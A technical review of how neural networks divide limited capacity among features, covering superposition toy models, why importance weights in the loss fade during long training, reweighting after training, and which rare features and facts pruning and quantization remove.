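*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two yes/no features stored in one dimension. The network stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU can tell them apart unless both are present, when they cancel and both seem to be absent. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. When p is 1%, sharing the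 dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

To extend the example with weights and unequal frequencies, suppose a routine feature is present in 10% of cases and has a weight of 1, while a critical feature is present in 1% of cases and has a weight of w.

| Stored in the one dimension | Expected weighted error |
|---|---|
| Routine feature only | 0.01 · w |
| Both, with opposite signs | 0.001 · (1 + w) |
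| Critical feature only | 0.1 |

The network does best to ignore the critical feature if w is below about 0.11 and to give it the whole dimension if w is above 99. Between those values, the two features should share the dimension. Minimizing average error, where w is 1, therefore doesn't lead the network to drop the critical feature here, even though it is ten times rarer than the routine one.

Rarity has two opposite effects on whether a feature is worth storing. Ignoring a rare feature adds little to the loss, but storing it also causes little interference, because it seldom occurs together with other features. If the critical feature became ten times rarer, the error from ignoring it and the error from sharing would both fall by a factor of ten, so the weight at which sharing becomes worthwhile would stay at 0.11. The weight needed for a dimension of its own would rise from 99 to 999,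 because sharing would do less harm to the routine feature.

### Equal marginal benefits

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the same trade-off for any number of features. They measure the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The fraction is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon. A network that ignores a feature gives it a fraction of 0. The fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, D.

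Scherlis and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing D dimensions among the features. If a little more capacity reduces the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity to the first improves the network. At the optimum, the marginal benefit is therefore the same for every feature that occupies part of a dimension. It can be higher for a feature that already has a whole dimension, since a feature can't use more than one, and lower for a feature that has no capacity to give up. The rule for allocating bits works the same way.

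Sharing also requires diminishing returns, where each additional fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the one before. With increasing returns, a half-stored feature benefits more from extra capacity than an ignored one does, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i·x_i². The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of x⁴, called the kurtosis k, describes how rare and strong they are. It is 3 for a Gaussian feature. A feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes a uniformly distributed value has a kurtosis of 1.8 divided by the probability that it is present, or 9 if it is present 20% of the time. If n_i is the squared length of W_i, the expected loss is

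(k − 1) · Σ (n_i − v_i)² + 2 · Σ (W_i·W_j)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j

The first part is the error in the strength of each feature, and the second part is interference. Only the first part grows with k, so interference matters less when features are rarer. For k above 3, the best division is

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is chosen so that the fractions add up to D.

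With six features, three dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, the formula becomes C_i = (4v_i/λ − 1)/3. If five features have a coefficient v of 1, the sixth gets the following fraction of a dimension.

| Coefficient of the sixth feature | Its fraction | Fraction for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The network ignores the sixth feature if its coefficient is below about 0.36 and gives it a full dimension if the coefficient is above about 1.82. The loss from ignoring a feature grows with the square of its coefficient, so these thresholds correspond to weights of about 0.13 and 3.3 on the squared error.

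If each of the six features is present only 2% of the time, the kurtosis is 90 and the thresholds for the coefficient move to about 0.04 and 2.4. Nearly every feature is then worth storing, but a feature needs a larger coefficient to get a whole dimension. At a kurtosis of 3, both thresholds are 1, so a tiny difference between coefficients can determine whether a feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. All the features in this model are equally rare and have the same variance, so the calculation isolates the effect of rarity on interference but doesn't cover one rare feature among common ones.

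The thresholds also depend on the type of network. Scherlis and colleagues compared their model with Anthropic's, again with six features and three dimensions. In Anthropic's model, a feature could still share a dimension when its importance weight was orders of magnitude larger than the others. Over a wide range of weights, it occupied about half a dimension, presumably because it was paired with a feature pointing in the opposite direction. A large weight may therefore keep a feature from being dropped without giving it a dimension of its own.

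The shape of the loss can matter as much as the weights. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the experimenters raised the error to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead, the network spread the error almost evenly over all 100. A higher power penalizes one large error more than several small ones, which makes the network less likely to drop any feature completely. The outputs were still inexact, and with the fourth power they were on average only about 0.8 times as large as they should have been.

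### From toy models to language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a version of Anthropic's model to study how loss falls as a network gets wider. They gave every feature the same importance weight, so a feature's influence on the loss depended only on how often it occurred. They adjusted weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's parameters, to make superposition weaker or stronger without changing the data.

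Under weak superposition, the network stored the most frequent features almost perfectly and left out the rest. The loss was then close to 4/3, the average squared size of a feature when present, times the summed frequency of the features it had not learned. With importance weights, each frequency in this sum would be multiplied by that feature's weight, so a large enough weight could lead the network to store a rare feature.

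Under weak superposition, how much a wider network helps depends on the frequencies of the remaining features. If the number of features is unlimited and frequency falls with rank as 1/rank^1.2, doubling the number of dimensions reduces the loss by only about 13%, because many features remain and each is rare.

Under strong superposition, the network stored all the features, including rare ones, in overlapping directions. When many directions are spread out in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions. The most frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions, while rarer ones overlapped more, so the network stored rare features less accurately than common ones.

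Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and looked at the last layer, which has a direction for each token. Such models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions (m). The models appeared to represent all the tokens, and the average squared overlap between the tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that strong superposition predicts.

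This evidence about why larger models do better is indirect. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support one interpretation of the last layer but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the toy model leaves out the accuracy language models lose when their other layers process text. A token is a much simpler unit than a fact or a dangerous situation, so a model that keeps every token may still fail to store many rare facts.

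In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 statistically identical features with equal weights and frequencies. About 50 features were present at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and nearly erased others, so a lack of capacity can make a network drop features even when all are equally important. Wider networks stored more features, and at a critical width they stored all of them.

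The critical width grows roughly in proportion to

E · log(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. With 10,000 features and 50 present, this expression is about 265. Doubling the total number of features raises it to about 300, but doubling the number present at once raises it to about 460. How many features occur together therefore matters more than how many exist. By this reasoning, a driving model would need more capacity for a crowded junction than for a long list of obstacles that appear one at a time.

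Guo and colleagues also tried unequal frequencies. The networks stored the most frequent features first and had to be wider before they stored all of them. The two effects of rarity no longer cancel as they did with two features in one dimension, probably because many overlapping features create noise in a rare feature's output even when that feature is absent. As the feature gets rarer, the benefit of storing it shrinks but this noise doesn't.

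Some evidence suggests that features compete for capacity in networks that have to compute something. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in small networks trained on logic problems. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced that number by up to half. The paper explains that dropout forces a network to store each feature in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network loses the less essential ones. Narrow networks lost more features than wide ones, as this explanation predicts.

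Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the idea to much larger networks. They looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, and argued that such neurons mostly represent a single feature each. In their mathematical model, a network with N neurons chooses how cleanly to isolate each feature, s_r, so as to maximise

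Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r at most proportional to N

The marginal benefit of isolating feature r further is w_r/(1 + s_r). Setting this equal to a common value λ gives s_r = w_r/λ − 1, or zero if that is negative. This is another form of water-filling, in which important features get mostly dedicated neurons and less important ones remain mixed together.

If a feature's importance falls with its rank as 1/rank^β, with β above 1, the number of cleanly isolated features should grow as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons, N. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, the number of matching neurons grew with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave only three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

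The matching neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models. They responded to code and mathematics more often relative to their share of the data, although all the Pythia models had trained on the same mixture. This fits the idea that extra capacity goes to less important features. But Dravid and colleagues assumed the ranking of features by importance instead of measuring it. Their definition of importance combines how often a feature occurs with how useful it is for prediction and for the task, so the results can't show how much a higher weight would help a rare feature.

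### What toy models leave out

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which findings from their small networks generalise to real ones. In most of these models, the features are independent and the researchers know them in advance. Features in real data are often correlated, which can increase or decrease the error caused by sharing a dimension. Two features that never occur together can share one with almost no error. Features that often occur together may need separate directions, or the network may be able to use one to help reconstruct the other.

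Storing features also takes less width than computing with them. Shi and colleagues review work by Adler and Shavit, who compared storage and computation for yes/no features when only a few are present at a time. The width needed to store the features grows with the logarithm of their number. For computation, Adler and Shavit considered features of the form "both A and B are present". If a network of fixed depth and precision can be set up to compute any ordered list of these, its width must grow at least as fast as the square root of the list's length. A layer may therefore be wide enough to store all the relevant features but too narrow to combine them into a decision.

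Most of the formulas describe the best possible division of capacity, which training may not reach. They also assume that the network is trained at its final size, and shrinking a trained network can affect features differently. For example, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that when some of a language model's parameters were pruned, rare features survived better than frequent ones.

The biggest obstacle to using importance weights in practice is that engineers usually don't know which features a large network uses, so they can't weight each feature directly as the toy models do. They can weight a training example, but this multiplies the loss on everything in it. Heavily weighting an image of a child on a road also increases the influence of the road surface, the weather and the parked cars. The weight favours the child over these other features only if those features also appear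 in many images with ordinary weights.

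## Training large neural networks with a weighted loss

An importance weight on an input changes a model mainly when the model can't fit every training example, so that reducing the error on one example increases the error on another. Many large neural networks can fit all their training data, so this conflict largely disappears for them.

The earlier formula for weights on outcomes, p = wq/(wq + 1 − q), holds even for a model with unlimited capacity, but it may not describe a network's predictions on its training set. That set usually contains each X-ray only once, with a single label, so even if 30% of patients with similar X-rays are ill, a flexible enough network gets the lowest training loss by predicting almost exactly 0 or 1 for each image, whatever the weight.

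### Why the effect fades

A classifier computes a score for each example and chooses a class according to whether the score is above or below zero. The margin m of an example is the distance of its score from zero on the correct side. For large margins, log loss is close to e^(−m), so a weight of w gives a loss of

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 1,000, log w is 6.9. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by enlarging the parameters, which increases all the margins. The 6.9 stays fixed, so it matters less as the margins grow.

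Suppose a model with score θx + b is trained on two examples, a positive one at x = 1 with a weight of 1,000 and a negative one at x = −1 with a weight of 1. As training continues, the margin of the positive example settles at 6.9 above that of the negative one. The boundary between the classes is at x = −0.41 when the negative example has a margin of 5, at −0.06 when the margin is 50, and at −0.007 when it is 500. The boundary approaches 0, where it would be without weights.

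Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on log loss tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains that weights can't move this boundary because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't change which points are nearest.

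Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that linear classifiers reach the same limit with any weights between fixed bounds. For certain nonlinear networks, they prove that the margin approaches the same maximum whatever the weights are. Convergence is slow, and in the linear result the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. In the example with two points, reaching a smaller margin of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. The theory therefore doesn't show how much of the weights' effect is left after a training run of ordinary length.

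### How long the effect lasts

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, were the first to measure this in realistic networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and repeated each one nine times. Each run made 1,000 passes through the training data.

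Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect on that number, and all the networks had an accuracy of 80% to 85%. Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed about individual images. When each of the 17 weightings labelled a test image by majority vote among its nine runs, 82% of the weightings gave the same label on average. Among runs with the same weights and different random starting points, 78% agreed. The vote removes some random variation, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that the weights mattered little more than chance did. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test over 500 epochs and also found that the effect disappeared.

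Byrd and Lipton then gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, so that no correct rule could fit every image. The network fitted them all anyway, and the weights still had little effect.

The weights lost their influence slowly. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as matching took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers typically train BERT on such a task for three or four. A weighted loss can therefore still have a large effect on a briefly fine-tuned language model. The argument about separable data also doesn't apply to a model that never fits its training data, such as a language model that reads most of its training text only once.

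In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With an unweighted loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights that balanced the classes, it made similar progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

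They explain this with a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction can be calculated exactly. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the network learns to tell common classes apart about √R times as fast as rare ones. Giving the rare classes √R times the weight makes the two speeds equal. For a ratio of 10 to 1, the weight is about 3.2, instead of the 10 that full balancing would use. The simplified network reaches the same final state with or without weights, so the only benefit is that it learns to tell rare classes apart sooner.

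### When the weights still matter

Stopping training early can keep some of the effect, because it stops the margins from growing. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, works in a similar way. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect, whereas dropout, which doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, for reasons they could not fully explain. The influence of a weight of 100 therefore depends on the length of training and the strength of the penalty. This is a problem in practice, because an engineer who changes either setting also changes how much the costs count.

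Xu and colleagues show that weights also affect the speed of training. Linear classifiers approach the maximum-margin boundary faster if the examples near it have larger weights. When a linear classifier can't separate the data, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the overlapping examples. If a second model learns the weights during training, Xu and colleagues expect the weights to become equal eventually, and they observed this in a small experiment.

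Unlike weighting, removing examples can change which points are nearest to the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training data, the network labelled more test images as the other animal. Weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. They suggest deleting examples from the larger class as an alternative to weighting when there is plenty of data.

Weights remain effective when engineers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which often has too few parameters to separate the new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that gives two classes equal error rates in this case. They assume squared error and bell-shaped clusters of data. If the rare class makes up a share π of the examples, the common class is r times as large, and δ is the number of inputs to the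 layer divided by the number of examples, the weight on the rare class should be

r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is 0 and the formula gives r, the usual balancing weight. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight makes the errors equal. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, a layer with 512 inputs would therefore need more than 25,600 examples for such a weight to exist.

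Stromberg and colleagues found in tests on photographs of faces that, as predicted, fewer examples required a larger weight. In their calculations, weighting also worked better than deleting common examples, because deletion leaves even less data per input. They aimed to reduce the error rate of the worse class, so their formula doesn't give the weight that minimises decision loss when one type of error is more harmful than the other.

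### Losses that preserve the effect

Wang and colleagues trace the fading to the exponential tail of log loss, which turns a weight into a fixed subtraction from the margin. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, in the simplest case as 1/m, where m is the margin. In the example with two points, each margin then grows as the cube root of the product of its weight and the training time. A weight of 1,000 on the positive example keeps its margin ten times as large as the other throughout training, so the boundary stays at about x = −0.82.

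The cube root also requires larger weights than usual. In a linear model with many more dimensions than examples, Wang and colleagues show that the ratio of the common class's influence on the parameters to the rare class's is τ/w^(1/3), where τ is how many times larger the common class is and w is the weight on the rare class. Equal influence requires a weight of about τ³, which is 1,000 for classes in a ratio of 10 to 1. They prove that with such weights, and with clusters of data far enough apart, the test error approaches zero as the dimensions and the number of examples grow. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier's test error stays at or above one eighth.

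They tested the idea by training neural networks on two tasks. One had ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data, and the other used photographs of faces from four groups of very unequal size. They trained every network until it fitted all the training examples. The new weighted loss beat the usual weighted log loss on both tasks, by up to 9% in test accuracy, and raising the weights to a power helped further. Training became unstable before the power reached 3, so they used 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces. Stopping training early improved the results with both losses, but the new loss then kept a statistically significant lead only on the animals.

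Other methods adjust the scores (logits) inside the loss. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes the label-distribution-aware margin loss, which requires a larger margin for rarer classes. The margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's frequency, so a class that is 16 times rarer must have twice the margin. Another method, by Aditya Menon and colleagues, adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training, so an example of a rare class needs a higher score to reach the same loss.

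Wang and colleagues note that adding a constant to a score is much the same as weighting an exponential loss, so its effect should also fade unless training stops early or uses regularisation. Multiplying a class's scores by a constant has a lasting effect, but they found little guidance on how to choose the constant. In their experiments, however, Menon's additive adjustment did about as well as the new loss on the cats and dogs, even though the networks fitted all their training data without strong regularisation. Perhaps the runs were too short for the effect to disappear. A method that combines addition and multiplication did 2% better than the new loss, but only after a more thorough search for good settings had raised its accuracy by about 10%. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on how carefully each one is tuned.

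### Applying the costs after training

In ex post weighting, engineers train a model without weights and then adjust its scores. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the formula for balancing classes, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency in the training data from that class's score. This is the same as dividing each class's predicted probability by its frequency and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a disease affects 1% of patients, this has the same effect as giving patients who have it a weight of 99. To apply decision weights instead, engineers add the logarithm of each class's weight to its score. Both adjustments are made after training, so their effect can't fade during it.

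Adjusting predictions this way requires a model that is calibrated on the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes. A network that has memorised its training data is often too confident. If it predicts 0.01% for a patient whose true risk is 5%, a weight of 99 raises the prediction only to about 1%, instead of the correct 84%. Recalibrating the model on separate data can reduce this problem. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a model of limited capacity may not have learned the class frequencies accurately, and recommends estimating them from the model's predictions instead of counting training examples.

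Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with ex post weighting. They trained one group of networks on the weighted log loss. They trained the other on ordinary log loss, then multiplied each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaled the results. All the networks had already been trained on a large general image collection. The tests used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with either one disease or "no finding", and two collections of everyday images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all but one of the tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. The remaining test used weights that balanced the X-ray classes.

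They judged both groups by the weighted loss on test images, which is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise. They also scored the final classifications, counting each correct answer in proportion to the weight of its class. The table gives averages over five runs. Lower losses and higher classification scores are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Score, weighted training | Score, ex post weighting |
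|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes balanced | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

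Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every test. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, it was ahead at every epoch. The final classifications differed much less, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold. The average classification scores were equal for an enlarged heart and infiltration. The score for pneumonia rests on few patients, since only about 0.3% of the X-rays show it, which would put roughly 55 of them among the test images.

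### Why weighted training did worse

Autor and colleagues explain the result by how much learning reduces the network's loss. With a weight of 99, the best prediction for a patient with a true risk of 10% is 92%, and for a patient with a true risk of 50% it is 99%. A network that can't distinguish these patients can predict about 98% for both with only a slightly higher loss. In general, the effect of a small change in the true probability of class y on the loss is −w_y·log p_y. A larger weight increases w_y, but it also pushes the prediction p_y towards 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. If only one class has any weight, the network should always predict that class, and using the image doesn't reduce the loss. Increasing all the weights together doesn't help, since engineers would have to reduce the size of the training steps to compensate.

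This explanation needs a qualification, because the weighted loss does reward some distinctions more. If failing to treat a patient who needs it is 99 times as bad as treating one who doesn't, the decision changes at a risk of 1%. Separating patients at 0.5% from patients at 2% is then valuable, while separating 10% from 50% changes no treatment. For a feature that splits a group of patients into equal halves, separating 10% from 50% reduces ordinary log loss about 42 times as much as separating 0.5% from 2%, but reduces the weighted loss only about three times as much. The weights therefore shift the relative reward for learning towards the threshold, as a decision-maker would want. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal reward is higher at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could be better where early learning is very easy.

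So the lost reward in the middle of the range can do harm only indirectly. For example, a network may first learn to recognise pneumonia from obvious cases and then use the same features on doubtful ones. Weakening the reward for obvious cases would then slow learning on both.

Noise may also contribute. The training set contained roughly 190 images of pneumonia among 64,000, and giving each of those images a weight of 99 reduces the effective sample size to about 3,500. Autor and colleagues doubt that this inefficiency is the main cause. If it were, they argue, unweighted training should do better without any adjustment, but in their tests the unadjusted predictions did worse than weighted training. That comparison doesn't rule out noise, because unadjusted predictions estimate the true probability q, while the loss with weight w is lowest at wq/(wq + 1 − q), so they would do badly on this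 measure however efficiently the network had learned.

The evidence is also limited. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and it tests only three image collections, two types of network and, apart from the balanced test, a single extreme weight of 99. A weight of 3 or 10 distorts predictions much less, so the results provide little evidence about moderate weights. The researchers chose the best epoch for each method on the test images, which makes both sets of losses somewhat optimistic. In their earlier work, which trained networks only to classify X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, ex post weighting had a small advantage. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which found that including the costs in the decision matters more than whether they are included during training or afterwards.

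Applying the weight after training also can't restore information the model never learned. If a network hasn't learned to use a rare sign of disease and predicts a risk of 1% for everyone, a weight of 99 turns this into 50% for everyone, and the doctor still can't tell who is ill. The large pretrained networks in these tests probably had enough capacity for the relevant features. A small network may have to drop some of them, and the weight can affect which ones it keeps only if engineers apply it during training.

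## What pruning and quantization remove

Engineers often make a small network by training a large one and then shrinking it. Pruning sets some of the network's parameters to zero, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. Both reduce the capacity that training divided among features. Most current methods for language models compress the network without retraining it, so what the model keeps depends on a second loss, which the method uses to estimate how much harm each change does.

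### How methods score a parameter

The simplest pruning method removes the parameters closest to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla argued in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990) that size is a poor guide, and proposed estimating how much the training loss would rise without the parameter. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the rise depends on the curvature. If H_mm is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameter w_m, setting that parameter to zero raises the loss by about

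½ · H_mm · w_m²

This estimate is called the parameter's saliency. A small parameter can have a high saliency if the loss curves steeply around it.

The formula assumes that parameters don't interact. Hassibi and Stork dropped this assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for the one it removes. This reduces the increase in loss to w_m²/(2·[H⁻¹]_mm), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the full matrix of second derivatives.

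That matrix is far too large to compute for a language model with billions of parameters. *SparseGPT* (2023), a pruning method, and *GPTQ* (2022), a quantization method, therefore treat one layer at a time and replace the training loss with the error in the layer's output. If X holds the layer's inputs, with one row per token, and W holds its parameters, they look for a compressed matrix Ŵ that makes this error small:

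‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖²

The inputs come from running the compression sample through the model. GPTQ's sample was 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. *SpenseGPT* (2026) explains in its account of SparseGPT that the second derivatives of this error depend only on XᵀX. The same matrix therefore applies to the parameters for every output of the layer.

For example, suppose two inputs each have a mean square of 1, and their product averages 0.9. Removing the parameter w on the first input causes a mean squared error of w² per token in the output if nothing else changes. If the method also adds 0.9w to the parameter on the second input, the error falls to 0.19w².

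GPTQ compensates for rounding in the same way. Suppose both parameters are 0.4, both inputs are almost always 1, and the compressed parameters must be whole numbers. Plain rounding turns both parameters into 0, so the output falls from 0.8 to 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds nearly all of the lost 0.4 to the second, and rounds the result to 1, so the output is off by only 0.2. But on a rare token where only the second input is active, the output should be 0.4 and is now 1. This error of 0.6 is larger than the 0.4 from plain rounding.

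*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, a faster pruning method that doesn't compensate. It gives the parameter w_ij, which connects input j to output i, the score

|w_ij| · ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j. As *MaZO* (2025) specifies, the sum runs over every token in the sample. For each output, Wanda removes the parameters with the lowest scores. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that this works much better than removing the smallest parameters because some inputs in language models are consistently much larger than others. The square of the score is exactly how much the layer's output error would rise if that parameter alone were zero, so Wanda amounts to Optimal Brain Damage applied to a single layer.

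### How the compression sample sets the weights

All three methods for language models sum squared errors over the tokens in the sample, counting each token once. As with average error, a kind of token therefore counts in proportion to how often it appears in the sample.

Suppose a parameter of 1 acts on an input that is 10 in 0.1% of tokens and 0 in the rest, and a parameter of 0.5 acts on an input that is always 1. Dividing Wanda's scores by the square root of the number of tokens doesn't change their order, and gives √(0.001 × 10²) = 0.32 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If Wanda must remove one of them, it removes the first, although the first contributes 20 times as much to the output as the second when its input isn't 0.

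An importance weight on the rare tokens can reverse this. Multiplying their squared inputs by slightly more than 2.5 gives the first parameter the higher score, as does putting slightly more than 2.5 times as many of these tokens in the sample. But the weight works only if the sample contains such tokens. GPTQ's sample has about 262,000 tokens, so a kind of token that occurs once in a million would be missing from roughly three quarters of such samples, if its occurrences were independent. A parameter that matters only for that kind of token then scores zero, whatever weight the token is given.

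A layer's output error is less directly related to the model's decision than the training loss is. It gives equal weight to equal errors in all the outputs, even though some may hardly change the model's answer.

### Images that compressed networks get wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues gave the first systematic evidence that compression can cause uneven losses even when accuracy stays steady. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the smallest parameters gradually during training, so this pruning used no compression sample, and average error on the training data guided which parameters remained. They also quantized trained networks.

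In the table, an affected class is one whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. An affected image is one of the 50,000 test images for which the most common answer of the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 originals.

| Compression | Accuracy | Affected classes | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
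| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit numbers (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 70% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points but changed the relative accuracy of more than a third of the classes. Some classes improved, but the average decrease was much larger than the average increase.

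The lowest figures probably reflect chance. At the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected even if compression did nothing. Storing a network's numbers with 16 bits barely changes it, yet 2,019 images count as affected, which suggests that about 4% of the images are so ambiguous that the most common answer for them changes easily. At 70% and 90% pruning, the counts of affected classes and images are well above these levels.

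Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning, but that depends on which level of pruning is used for comparison. At the same accuracy of 76.46%, 8-bit quantization affected more classes than 30% pruning. But using 8 bits per number instead of the usual 32 saves 75% of the space, which is closer to the saving from 70% pruning, and 70% pruning affected three times as many classes as quantization.

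The affected images were hard even for the original networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. The label was wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the affected images, against 9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) and required a fine distinction (44% against 9%), such as between two species of crab.

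The forgotten images therefore include both rare cases that deserve more weight and labelling errors that deserve less. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) mixed rare and deliberately mislabelled images into a training set and found that a network's confidence could not separate the two by the end of ordinary training. Training on altered copies of the least certain images did separate them, because the network gradually learned the rare images while its confidence on the mislabelled ones stayed lowest. Giving more weight to everything a compressed network gets wrong would therefore also amplify the effect of labelling errors.

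### Whether language models lose rare facts first

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, compressed with 11 methods, on questions about well-known and obscure entities. The compressed models were still most accurate on well-known entities, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on these than on obscure ones. The difference was small with 4-bit quantization. When pruning removed a fixed number of parameters from each small group, the share of original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure entities than for all questions together. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

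Wu and colleagues also found that mild compression turned between 22% and 35% of the right answers on the first set of questions into wrong ones. The models' median confidence in these wrong answers was still around 0.4 to 0.6.

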